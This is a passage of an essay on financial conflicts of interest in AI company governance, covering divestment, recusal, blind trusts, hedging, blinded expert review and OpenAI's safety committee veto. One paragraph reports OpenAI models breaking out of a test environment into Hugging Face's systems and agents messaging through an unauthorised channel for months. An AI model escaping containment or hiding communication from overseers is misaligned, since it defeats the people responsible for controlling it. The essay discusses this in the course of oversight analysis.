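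A ban on direct holdings still allows small indirect ones. Suppose a trustee has $2 million in an index fund, and Anthropic makes up 2% of the fund. The trustee's indirect stake is $40,000, and if Anthropic's share price halved, the trustee would lose $20,000. The federal exemption for diversified funds would cover an interest like this one.

A trustee's other job can also create a conflict. Jason Matheny, who runs the policy research group RAND, was one of the first five trustees and left over a possible conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The founders' giving could create another conflict, because the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a large global health charity that might receive some of the pledged billions. The founders haven't chosen recipients,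 so this is only a possible interest. They could remove it by promising not to fund any organisation that a trustee runs.

### Sam Altman's missing stake

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has gone further than Anthropic's founders. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. In September 2024, as OpenAI planned its restructuring, he told staff there were no plans to give him a "giant equity" stake, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (2024). That December he said in an interview that he had a tiny indirect interest through an old investment fund. In February 2026 he still had no equity of his own and earned a salary of about $76,000, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. In May, Fortune listed his stake and pay among the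 details that a future stock market filing might reveal.

If this is still Altman's position, he has almost none of the direct financial interest of the chief executive in the invented case, and tripling OpenAI's value would add very little to his fortune through its shares. However, he has outside investments, some in companies that do business with OpenAI, and he could receive OpenAI shares later. An executive who expects an award of 1% of a company gains $1 billion from every $100 billion added to its value before the award, even while owning no shares. A written promise never to accept equity would remove that incentive.

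Even if a chief executive divests, his colleagues still have a financial interest in the company. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay, as Fore reported, and Brockman's stake alone is worth thousands of times that average. A chief executive needs these people to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. An executive without shares who paused the company's work would still have to face thousands of colleagues whose savings had shrunk.

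OpenAI has not obviously been more cautious than rivals whose chief executives own billions of dollars in stock. One example isn't conclusive, since Altman's ambitions and OpenAI's need for capital could outweigh any effect. But OpenAI's record suggests that removing one person's stake, even the chief executive's, changes less than one might hope.

### Are people with no stake accountable?

The main objection to divestment is that people with no financial stake may make bad decisions and bear none of the losses. Unlike an owner, a trustee on a fixed fee loses no money if their decisions ruin the company.

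Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard develop the objection in a piece published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They say OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to give up. They know of only one earlier case, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the agreement left an independent board in charge of its social mission, and most of the board's members could choose their own successors.

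In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in territory occupied by Israel. Several American states sold investments in Unilever in response. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the territory. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission, according to the abstract reproduced on LexBlog.

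But this is one case, and Unilever's investors bore much of the cost. If the independent directors had owned Unilever stock, they would have had a reason to consider that cost. An AI disaster would mostly hurt people who own no shares, so paying directors in stock could make them worse judges of a risky release, as in the earlier example. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly argues that because shareholders elect, remove and sue directors, ordinary accountability pushes a board towards shareholders' interests, even when the harm to others is very large.

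Society already trusts people with no financial stake to make important decisions. A judge may not own shares in a company that comes before the court, and few people think that makes judges careless. Judges are still accountable because they have to publish their reasons and a higher court can overturn them.

Anthropic's trustees also face some checks. They serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide whether to reappoint them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's original design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under that design, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, and a big enough majority of shareholders can change those terms without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI to repeat the Ben & Jerry's failure.

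But these checks mostly protect investors. If the trustees approved a profitable model that was too dangerous, the shareholders would have little reason to intervene, and the public couldn't vote the trustees out. Outsiders couldn't read the rules until recently. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, noted that they were still undisclosed four days before the filing. The objection is right that the trustees lack accountability, but giving them shares would make them answer to investors rather than the public. Requiring them to publish their reasons and letting an outside body remove them would address the problem more directly.

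A part-time trustee might also be careless. Shares in the company would give the trustee a reason to work harder, but also a financial reason to favor some decisions over others. A fee for time worked avoids this conflict of interest, but doesn't ensure that the trustee uses the time well.

A ban on holdings also makes it harder to recruit people who understand the technology, since many of them have worked for an AI company and own its stock. The first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who left for a government post. By October 2026 the trustees were a health charity executive, a national security analyst, an economist and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources, but on the most technical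 questions they probably have to rely on its staff, many of whom own shares.

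## Can AI leaders step aside from a decision?

An executive who won't sell a holding can still stay out of the decisions that affect it. This is easiest with a single deal that colleagues can settle while the rest of the company's work goes on. OpenAI's dealings with Helion Energy, a start-up trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, nearly fit that description.

### Altman and Helion

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and became its chairman that year. He put in another $375 million in 2021 and owns about a third of the company, according to GeekWire. In March 2026 he left the board because OpenAI and Helion were starting to explore a large partnership. He kept his stake and said he would recuse himself from the negotiations. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI might take an eighth of Helion's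 output at first, with 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035. Fifty gigawatts is roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, and Helion hasn't yet finished its first commercial plant.

Recusal ought to work here. OpenAI has other people who can buy electricity and compare Helion's terms with those of other suppliers. Its effectiveness became a public question in May 2026, when Altman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival AI developer, wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. He also accused Altman of self-dealing, which Altman denied.

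Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The stakes included about $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, $258 million in the anti-ageing drug company Retro Biosciences and just $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. The Helion figure is out of date. *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a valuation nearly three times the previous one, which would make a one-third stake worth about $5 billion.

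Altman told the court he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024, which gave OpenAI a chance to buy Helion's power later. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". But in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion, and he had vouched for the deal. For a federal official, a recommendation counts as participation, so a cabinet secretary who did the same for a company they part-owned would not have recused themselves and might well have committed a crime. Delaware law requires much less. Section 144 doesn't stop a conflicted director from arguing for a deal before the disinterested directors vote on it.

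A later proposal shows the gap between the two standards. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May about his conflicts of interest, citing a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, raising the paper value of a one-third stake from under $2 billion to more than $11 billion. Altman had recused himself from the formal decision, according to Business Today's (2026) summary of the same report. But it is hard for employees to assess their boss's idea candidly, even if he won't vote on it. His push for the investment made some employees uneasy, and some stayed out of an internal chat channel about it because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

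Still, Altman's colleagues at OpenAI were able to turn the investment down, and the company took rights to buy Helion's electricity instead, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Helion then used those rights to attract other investors, which helped raise the value of Altman's stake anyway.

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman and Brockman both disclosed their financial interests in Helion to the board and did not vote on an earlier proposal to buy power from the company (Local News Matters, 2026). She still found the deal "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". Zilis has children with Musk, so she isn't a neutral witness, but her account of the disclosure and the vote supports Altman. Brockman's interest matters because a company's president is an obvious person to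 take over when the chief executive steps aside. According to the House letter, Brockman also owns stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed, and part of Altman's family fund.

In another case, the board asked Altman to take part in OpenAI's talks over a $200 million deal for data from Reddit, the social media company, even though he owned Reddit shares. Reddit's stock market debut in 2024 put the value of his stake above $600 million. Altman testified that the talks grew out of a legal threat and that the board wanted him there because he knew the background best. He said that other people were in the room, that the board would approve any final terms, and that this was a "standard corporate recusal". A federal ethics official would probably call it a waiver, since the board knew about the conflict and decided it needed him anyway.

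OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told the court that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Helion also said that Altman had recused himself, and that he left its board so the companies could explore working together. The House committee wanted OpenAI's conflict policies and the records of an audit committee that the board created to review such conflicts after Altman returned in 2023. Wieder pointed out in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that OpenAI never disclosed what the audit committee found.

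The House committee's chairman and ten state attorneys general who asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI are Republicans, and Musk is a competitor, so some of the critics may have political or commercial motives. But the most important facts about Altman's part in the Helion and Reddit deals come from his own testimony.

A stricter recusal would be fairly easy to design. Altman would say nothing to colleagues about Helion, and someone with no stake in it would advise the board on energy suppliers. But it is hard to decide which decisions the recusal should cover. Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time goes on securing energy and computing power. If OpenAI signs a large contract for gas or solar power, it needs less from Helion, so a recusal that covered every decision affecting his stake would remove him from one of his main jobs.

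### Directors with other AI companies

Boards usually handle conflicts case by case. Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School told Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, that the director discloses the conflict and the board usually lets them keep both roles as long as they leave the room when it comes up. Some people object that a director who leaves the room still knows both companies' secrets.

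Meyer's examples included Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board after co-founding Inflection, a start-up whose AI assistant competed with Microsoft's. Nell Minow, a veteran adviser on corporate governance, doubted that recusal from particular briefings or votes would be enough in such cases, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy".

OpenAI's board has had several conflicts of this kind. Robison (2024) reported that Taylor, who runs the AI start-up Sierra, promised to recuse himself where its business might overlap with OpenAI's. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, which offers access to several companies' chatbots. Altman said D'Angelo recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave the board if necessary. Hoffman left the board in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology.

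Taylor can easily keep his promise to step aside when the board considers a contract with Sierra. But releasing a powerful new model could help or hurt almost any company that builds AI products. If he stepped aside from every decision that might affect Sierra's value, OpenAI would have to make its most important choices without its chair.

### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

OpenAI once had a rule for these larger decisions. When it set up a profit-making partnership under its nonprofit's control in March 2019, it announced two limits on the nonprofit's directors (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. And only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with OpenAI's mission, including any payouts to investors or employees.

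The board had eight members at the time, so no more than three could hold stakes and at least five would always be free to vote. This was a much better design than ordinary corporate recusal because it covered conflicts between the company's investors and the public, which section 144 largely ignores, and ensured there were enough directors without stakes to decide. Its main weakness was that someone had to decide when the interests "may conflict", which on a broad reading includes nearly every release of a powerful model. The announcement also restricted only voting, so a director with a stake could apparently still argue for a decision.

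It was also unclear how the rule treated interests held through a foundation or a spouse. Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor in the partnership. Holden Karnofsky, another director and the head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, an OpenAI employee who acquired equity in the company. Section 208 would count both interests as the directors' own.

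Karnofsky's conflict grew after he left the board. By 2023 his wife was president of Anthropic, which she had co-founded, and he was planning to work on safety standards for AI companies. Answering readers' questions that year, he disclosed that she owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to give away 80% of her Anthropic equity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. Karnofsky said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He thought he might limit himself to advice without formal powers, or decide he couldn't work in the area at all.

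Karnofsky was more open about his wife's Anthropic shares than most people in his position, and openness lets listeners discount what they hear. But he couldn't have worked on safety standards while recusing himself from matters that affected Anthropic, because any standard for frontier companies would affect it. Giving advice without formal powers wouldn't have solved the problem either, since companies and governments may adopt what a respected adviser recommends. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its safety policies. That made his allegiance obvious to outsiders, but his wife's shares are worth far more now than when he disclosed them.

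OpenAI's 2019 rule changed. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that most of the board was independent and that independent directors held no equity, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure. In November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, Fortune (2023) reported that none of its six members could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. But Brockman was one of the six and had a stake, so the ban probably applied only to independent directors.

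In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the old structure with a public benefit corporation. Its agreement with the California Attorney General sets no limit on directors' shareholdings and doesn't bar shareholders from voting on safety. OpenAI may have such limits in its conflict of interest policy, but it hasn't published the details.

### The safety committee and its veto

Under the agreement, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The 2019 rule barred directors with a stake from voting on certain questions, but the agreement lets them vote and relies on them to ignore the stake.

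But there is a second, stronger safeguard, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The agreement promises the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can order precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

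OpenAI can have a check on Altman's release decisions without requiring him to step aside. A group of employees assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). A committee can then intervene, and *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) describes it as having the final authority over releases. This veto has an advantage over recusal because the company keeps the chief executive's knowledge and still has a check on his judgment. But a veto can only stop an action, so if caution required the company to act, the committee would have to persuade people with a financial interest in the outcome.

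The committee's independence depends on who sits on it. Under the Delaware Department of Justice's published conditions, its chair, Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board without being a member, and receives the same information as the directors. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board and the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment, about a month before the deadline, seems to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the foundation.

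Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for the directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement addresses this with annual training on the duties they owe to each organisation, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help a director who is confused about the two roles, but it doesn't change what the director stands to gain.

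Experts disagreed about how much the committee would do. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School expected it to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence against Weissman's view in the Musk trial, where he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data, without any pushback.

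Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed how OpenAI was keeping to the agreement, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. Neither of the two requests met resistance, but we don't know what would happen if a delay cost the company billions of dollars. In September 2026, OpenAI did decide not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

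The committee's bigger problem may be a lack of information, since it can veto only what it hears about. Its members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

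### Who is left among the seven

In the invented case, seven people at an $800 billion company have five days to decide whether to disable every rival AI project in the world. The number who could take part depends heavily on the recusal rule:

| Rule | Who may take part | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware's section 144 | Everyone, since all shareholders gain in proportion | 7 |
| OpenAI's 2019 rule, if it covers only personal stakes | The investor and the professor | 2 |
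| A limit of $5 million, including a business partner's interests | The diplomat and the professor | 2 |
| The federal approach, with a limit of $15,000 | The professor | 1 |

The investor belongs in the group only on a very literal reading, because the venture fund's 5% stake is worth $40 billion. The diplomat's $2 million is far less, but it might be most of a retired person's savings. A serious recusal rule therefore removes the investor and everyone who runs the company, leaving the professor and possibly the diplomat.

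The professor would need a briefing. The people best placed to give one are the chief scientist, who owns $8 billion in shares, and the engineers and safety staff, who probably own shares too and report to the chief executive. The chief scientist would also be recused, and so couldn't advise on whether to act. The conflicted staff could serve as witnesses, answering the professor's questions in writing, stating what they own and making no recommendation. Courts routinely hear from witnesses with an interest in the case, and judges take that interest into account.

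That would work well for facts, such as how the system performed in tests, but less well for the most important estimate, the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe. A chief scientist who says 30% instead of 3% has in effect made a recommendation. The professor could ask the people who chose 2% and 40% to respond to each other's evidence, and might learn which had the better argument, although neither has seen the rival's system from the inside.

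Five days is probably too little time for the professor to start from nothing. The professor might spend the first day reading the file and finding a lawyer, and the second finding outside experts who own no shares in the company or its rivals. The experts would then have three days to examine a system that a large team spent months building. Even Henry Paulson, who had a department of lawyers, got his waiver too late. The professor would have a better chance with some staff and the same rights Kolter has to attend meetings and see the company's information, but these would have to be in place well before the emergency.

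The six who step aside can also still influence the decision. The chief executive still controls the engineers and the system, and the professor may want to stay on the board. If the professor can't reach a conclusion in time, the company does nothing, which is also a decision. Doing nothing may be right, because attacking every competitor is illegal and hard to undo, but nobody will have chosen it on its merits.

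### The price in expertise

Removing six people out of seven also loses their judgment. If each of the seven would get a question like this right 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the professor alone. Recusal is still worthwhile if the conflict of interest impairs their judgment enough. If their shares reduced the other six to 58%, a vote of all seven would do no better than the professor alone. In practice a smaller reduction would be enough, because their shares would tend to bias all six toward the same mistakes.

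The figures are invented, and nobody knows how much a $24 billion stake distorts a founder's judgment. Still, they suggest that a severe bias would justify excluding nearly everyone who understands the question, but a mild one, like the 10% difference in the study of drug committees, may not.

David Berger, one of the lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, described the same trade-off to Meyer. Silicon Valley companies often invite people with competing interests onto their boards because those people know the industry. Berger thought a company must weigh the risk against the loss of that knowledge, and ask whether it trusts the director's character. Federal ethics rules treat character as irrelevant to a waiver, and a founder's character is even harder to judge when the stakes are this high and the decision comes only once.

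Christiano's appointment shows that recusal can keep a government from using one of its most qualified people for the work he knows best. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation, which he now helps to run, announced that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The breadth makes sense because the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and a bad result for a rival's model could help OpenAI.

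OpenAI, however, gained a director who understands the technology and openly criticises the industry. Christiano has said that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. People like this are scarce, but a company needs only a few. If the invented company had appointed two more directors who were as able as the professor and owned no shares, the three, voting by majority, would be right 78% of the time. That would recover about half the accuracy lost when the other six stepped aside.

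## Can a blind trust work for an AI company's owner?

A blind trust could avoid that loss of expertise, because a founder would hand the shares to a trustee and still take part in every decision. It works only if the owner doesn't know what the trust holds, the trustee is independent of the owner, and the trustee replaces the original assets over time. The Senate Ethics Committee tells senators that a qualified blind trust resolves their conflicts because they neither know what it owns nor manage it. But Lyndon Johnson and Mark Carney both knew what they had put into their trusts, and the founder of an AI company would too.

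### Testing a founder's shares

If an Anthropic founder put all 240 million of their shares in a trust, the founder and anyone who had read the company's filings would know exactly what the trust held until the trustee sold the shares and bought something else.

The trustee's independence is easier to arrange, at least on paper. The Office of Government Ethics requires officials to use an independent trustee, but founders face no such rule. Private-sector trusts have no prescribed form, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor, although they are usually meant to create the same "mutual blindness" between owner and trustee.

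A trustee can be legally independent and still do whatever the owner wants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the Texas entrepreneurs Sam and Charles Wyly over offshore trusts that traded shares in companies the brothers helped run. According to Bessemer Trust (2018), the Wylys gave their requests to "trust protectors", who passed them to the trustees, who always complied. An earlier Tax Court decision had considered only an owner's enforceable legal powers and disregarded persuasion, so a trustee who always follows the owner's suggestions may still count as independent under that test.

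A founder's trust could have someone independent assess its information barrier every year, a tougher check that SEC staff have accepted in another setting. Some exchange-traded funds hide their daily holdings from the firms that trade with them. Guidance from the SEC (2017) lets those firms rely on that secrecy for one ownership test only if, among other conditions, the information barrier is independently assessed each year.

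Replacing the shares is slow. A trustee holding OpenAI stock would have to wait for a tender offer, just as an employee does. At Anthropic, the founders' lock-up would presumably bind the trustee too. After the lock-up, the trust and the founder would share one quarterly sales limit if the founder has at least 10% of the beneficial interest, because Rule 144, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), then counts them as the same person. The trustee could therefore sell no faster than the founder.

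Company insiders already use blind trusts, mainly to sell stock without breaking insider-trading law. Wilmington Trust, which offers them, explains that the trustee sells under a written plan and can keep selling when company rules would stop the insider from trading. Its example plan sells 10,000 shares a quarter, and at that rate one Anthropic founder's stake would take 6,000 years to sell. A founder could write a faster plan, but whoever writes the schedule knows roughly how many shares are left. The owner also can't adjust the pace later. The SEC's *Question 120.04* (2025) warns that an owner who can change the trust's portion of the sales limit loses the legal defence the trust was meant to provide.

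### What public filings reveal

Even a founder who left every decision to the trustee could follow many of the sales in public records. Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act requires a listed company's directors, senior executives and holders of more than 10% of a class of its shares to report their trades in its stock. They normally have two business days to file the report, called a Form 4, and the company must post it online by the end of the business day after it is filed.

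Whether a trust's sale needs a Form 4 depends mostly on who made the decision to sell. Rule 16a-8, which FindLaw reproduces, works out as follows for a founder who set up the trust and benefits from it:

| Who controls the trust's investments | Who reports a sale |
| --- | --- |
| The founder alone | The founder |
| The founder and the trustee together | Both the founder and the trust |
| An independent trustee alone, with more than 10% of a class of shares | The trust |
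| An independent trustee alone, with 10% or less | Nobody |

Section 16 reporting therefore applies mostly to founders whose trusts weren't blind anyway. One founder's 240 million shares are about 3% of their class of Anthropic stock, so a trust in which the trustee had sole control wouldn't have to report its trades on Form 4. But if all seven founders pooled their 1.69 billion shares in one trust, it would hold about 22% of the class and have to report every sale. Osterhoudt and Taback (2017) say that a trustee with control over such a holding generally counts as a large shareholder too.

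Form 144, a public notice of insider sales, reveals more about what a trust still holds. Insiders who sell under Rule 144 must file one unless they sell no more than 5,000 shares for no more than $50,000 in three months (17 C.F.R. § 239.144). At $83 a share, selling about 600 shares requires a notice. A trust with an independent trustee may still be subject to the rules for insiders, according to SEC guidance reproduced in PwC (2009). If a founder's trust had filed notices for 150 million shares and completed those sales, the founder could work out that 90 million remained, worth about $7.5 billion.

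Keeping the votes would also reveal the holding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of beneficial owner*, anyone who can direct how a share is voted counts as its beneficial owner, and the company lists its directors' beneficial holdings in its annual proxy statement. Anthropic's founders would lose little control by giving up those votes, because Anthropic has put their control in a separate share with no economic rights.

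Disclosure law prevents a blind trust from hiding sales of the company's own shares from the founder, but the founder should know about those sales anyway. A founder who believes the trust still holds $20 billion of stock will feel the same conflict of interest even if the trustee has sold it. Federal rules on officials' blind trusts require the trustee to tell the official about such sales for much the same reason. The trustee's later purchases should stay secret, and section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act doesn't stand in the way, because it covers only shares in the insider's own company.

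### Half the index

A broad index fund is the obvious replacement and needs no secrecy, because no single company has much effect on its value, but in 2026 an American index fund is largely an investment in AI. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the S&P 500 in October. *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500* (Scott, 2026) still put the share at nearly 50% in mid-November.

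The figure depends on which companies count. Goldman Sachs put it at about 45% in April, up from about 25% in late 2022, according to investingLive (2026). Hoffman (2026), in *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, used a much looser definition that took in 218 companies, including utilities and industrial suppliers. For someone with $1 billion in an S&P 500 fund, the estimates come to:

| Estimate | Share of the index | Amount that depends on AI |
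| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs, April | 45% | $450 million |
| Hoffman, July | 62% | $620 million |
| Bianco, October | 48.68% | $487 million |

Bianco's list seems the most useful of the three, because many of Hoffman's extra companies would comfortably survive an AI slump. On Bianco's figures, a $1 billion holding in the index would lose about $243 million if the AI companies lost half their value and the rest of the index didn't move. The same amount in a single AI company that lost half its value would lose $500 million. An Anthropic founder who sold 80% of their shares, paid the tax and put the remaining $10 billion in an index fund would still have about $4.9 billion invested in AI companies.

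Diversifying also changes which decisions would benefit the owner financially. An index investor also owns shares in the company's listed rivals and the chip makers, so they would probably lose money if one company used its AI to shut down all the others. That is better than owning only the company that attacks. But the investor would also lose money from a pause across the whole industry, which could make them too reluctant to support one. An index fund is therefore not neutral, though some people consider it so because its weights follow the market. The weights adjust only after AI shares have fallen and the investor has taken the loss.

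The federal exemption for diversified funds doesn't address this. But if AI counted as a sector, its share of the S&P 500 would be more than double the 20% sector limit for a qualified diversified trust.

A trustee could avoid AI companies and buy the other half of the index, which has recently moved slightly against the AI half, according to Bianco. Corporate bonds would only partly avoid AI exposure, since 15.4% of American investment-grade debt was tied to AI by April, according to figures in *AI Trade Risk* (Suresh, 2026). Government bonds would be affected too. If AI made the economy grow much faster, interest rates would probably rise and long-term bonds would fall in price. Short-term Treasury bills come closest to neutral, but even their value depends on the dollar and on a working government.

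A decision that could change the whole economy could affect the value of any asset. But conflict rules have never required perfect neutrality, since they ignore effects that come only through the general economy. A founder who moved everything into Treasury bills and a fund without AI companies would gain or lose from most AI decisions roughly as other savers do, which is about as much as a trust can achieve.

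### Hedges and exchange funds

A founder can also reduce their exposure to the share price without selling, for example through a common contract called a collar. Suppose a founder has 10 million shares priced at $100 each. A bank agrees to cover any loss below $95 a share, and in return it takes any gain above $105. Until the contract ends, the shares are worth between $950 million and $1.05 billion to the founder. If the chief executive in the invented case had a collar like this on the whole $24 billion stake, they would gain $1.2 billion instead of $48 billion if the company's value tripled.

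Federal law permits insiders to hedge their company's shares, but Section 16 forbids them to sell those shares short, which would let them profit from a fall in the price. SEC staff guidance allows a hedge that never exceeds the shares the insider owns, so an insider can reduce their exposure to zero but not below it.

The main obstacle to hedging is usually the company. Many listed companies forbid directors and executives to hedge their shares, and lock-up agreements usually do too. Shareholders like these bans because they want executives to lose money when the share price falls. But when a decision affects the public, the bans force the decision-maker to keep a financial interest that hedging would reduce. A company could make an exception for hedges that an independent committee has approved and disclosed.

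Hedging has other drawbacks. Tax law treats a hedge that removes nearly all the risk as a sale, so the founder may owe the tax they hoped to postpone. The contract also expires, and a founder whose collar ends next month can delay announcing a breakthrough until then. And a bank would be reluctant to take on $24 billion of risk in one company, especially within five days and when the other party knows what the engineers have just built.

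Another option is an exchange fund, in which several people with large holdings in different companies pool their shares and each receives a stake in the whole pool. They generally owe no tax when they swap, but usually have to stay in the fund for seven years to get the full benefit. A founder who contributed $100 million of stock to a $1 billion fund would cut that money's exposure to their own company by 90%. However, the pool consists of shares that wealthy people want to get rid of, and many of those are now probably in technology companies. A $20 billion stake would also make up most of almost any fund that accepted it.

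The swap probably wouldn't escape insider reporting either. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Change in form of beneficial ownership* (1996) exempts a transaction from Section 16 if it changes only the form of ownership. SEC staff refused that exemption to a director who wanted to exchange shares for a stake in a mutual fund, even though the fund would hold only that company's shares.

### Blinding the expert

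All these arrangements try to change what the owner holds or how much they know about their investments. Another approach leaves the investments unchanged and hides facts about the case from the person judging it. Someone who doesn't know which company made the model they are assessing can't easily favour the company whose shares they own.

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson developed this idea for lawsuits. In American courts, each side chooses and pays its own expert witnesses. In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) argued that this makes the experts on both sides look like hired guns and too often leads judges and juries to wrong conclusions. Under his proposal, a litigant goes to a neutral intermediary, who picks a qualified expert and pays them to review the case without telling them which side asked. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* compares the method to a double-blind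 medical trial.

A litigant could still consult several experts and use only the one who agreed. If each of five honest experts has a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one will is 83%. Jonah Gelbach, another legal scholar, calls this "expert mining". He considered making litigants reveal how many experts they had consulted, or excluding every opinion after the first. Robertson replied in *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution* that expert mining is one part of a broader bias, which blinding can address if disclosure rules support it.

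*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested whether blinding makes an expert more persuasive by showing 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. Using a blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of a favourable verdict. This finding gives litigants a reason to volunteer for blinding, but the study measured jurors' trust in the expert, not the expert's accuracy.

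An AI company could send an intermediary its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a model is safe enough to release. The intermediary would remove the names and choose the reviewers. But only a few companies build frontier models, and experts know them well. Reviewers could identify the developer within minutes from the model's writing style, its test scores or the vocabulary of the company's safety policy. The intermediary can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the developer. If the case could have come from any of three companies, correct guesses about a third of the time would show that the blinding worked, while 90% would show that it failed.

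Removing more clues would also remove evidence that reviewers need, because a company's record helps them judge whether its safeguards will hold. A reviewer of OpenAI's monitoring plans, for example, should probably know about the Hugging Face break-in. It therefore makes more sense to blind only parts of the review. One group could grade unlabeled test results from several companies' models, mixed together, and another could examine the named developer's security and past incidents. The intermediary could also include an old safety case with a known flaw to see whether the reviewers catch it.

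In the invented case, blinding might help most with the estimate that ranged from 2% to 40%. The professor could ask outside experts how likely "System X" is to cause a catastrophe, without revealing who built it or that the answer might lead to an attack on every rival. An expert who owned AI shares wouldn't know which answer would raise their value. But the experts would depend on a file written by the company's staff, who would know what was at stake. So the professor would need to have the person who said 2% and the one who said 40% write the file together.

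## Why do the remedies fail when the whole organisation benefits?

Divestment, recusal and blind trusts each deal with one person's asset, but a decision that enriches the whole company gives nearly everyone who works there a reason to favour it. Consulting an outside expert without revealing the company's name has a similar limitation, because the staff who write the expert's file would probably own shares too and would still hope for a particular answer.

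### What selling the shares leaves behind

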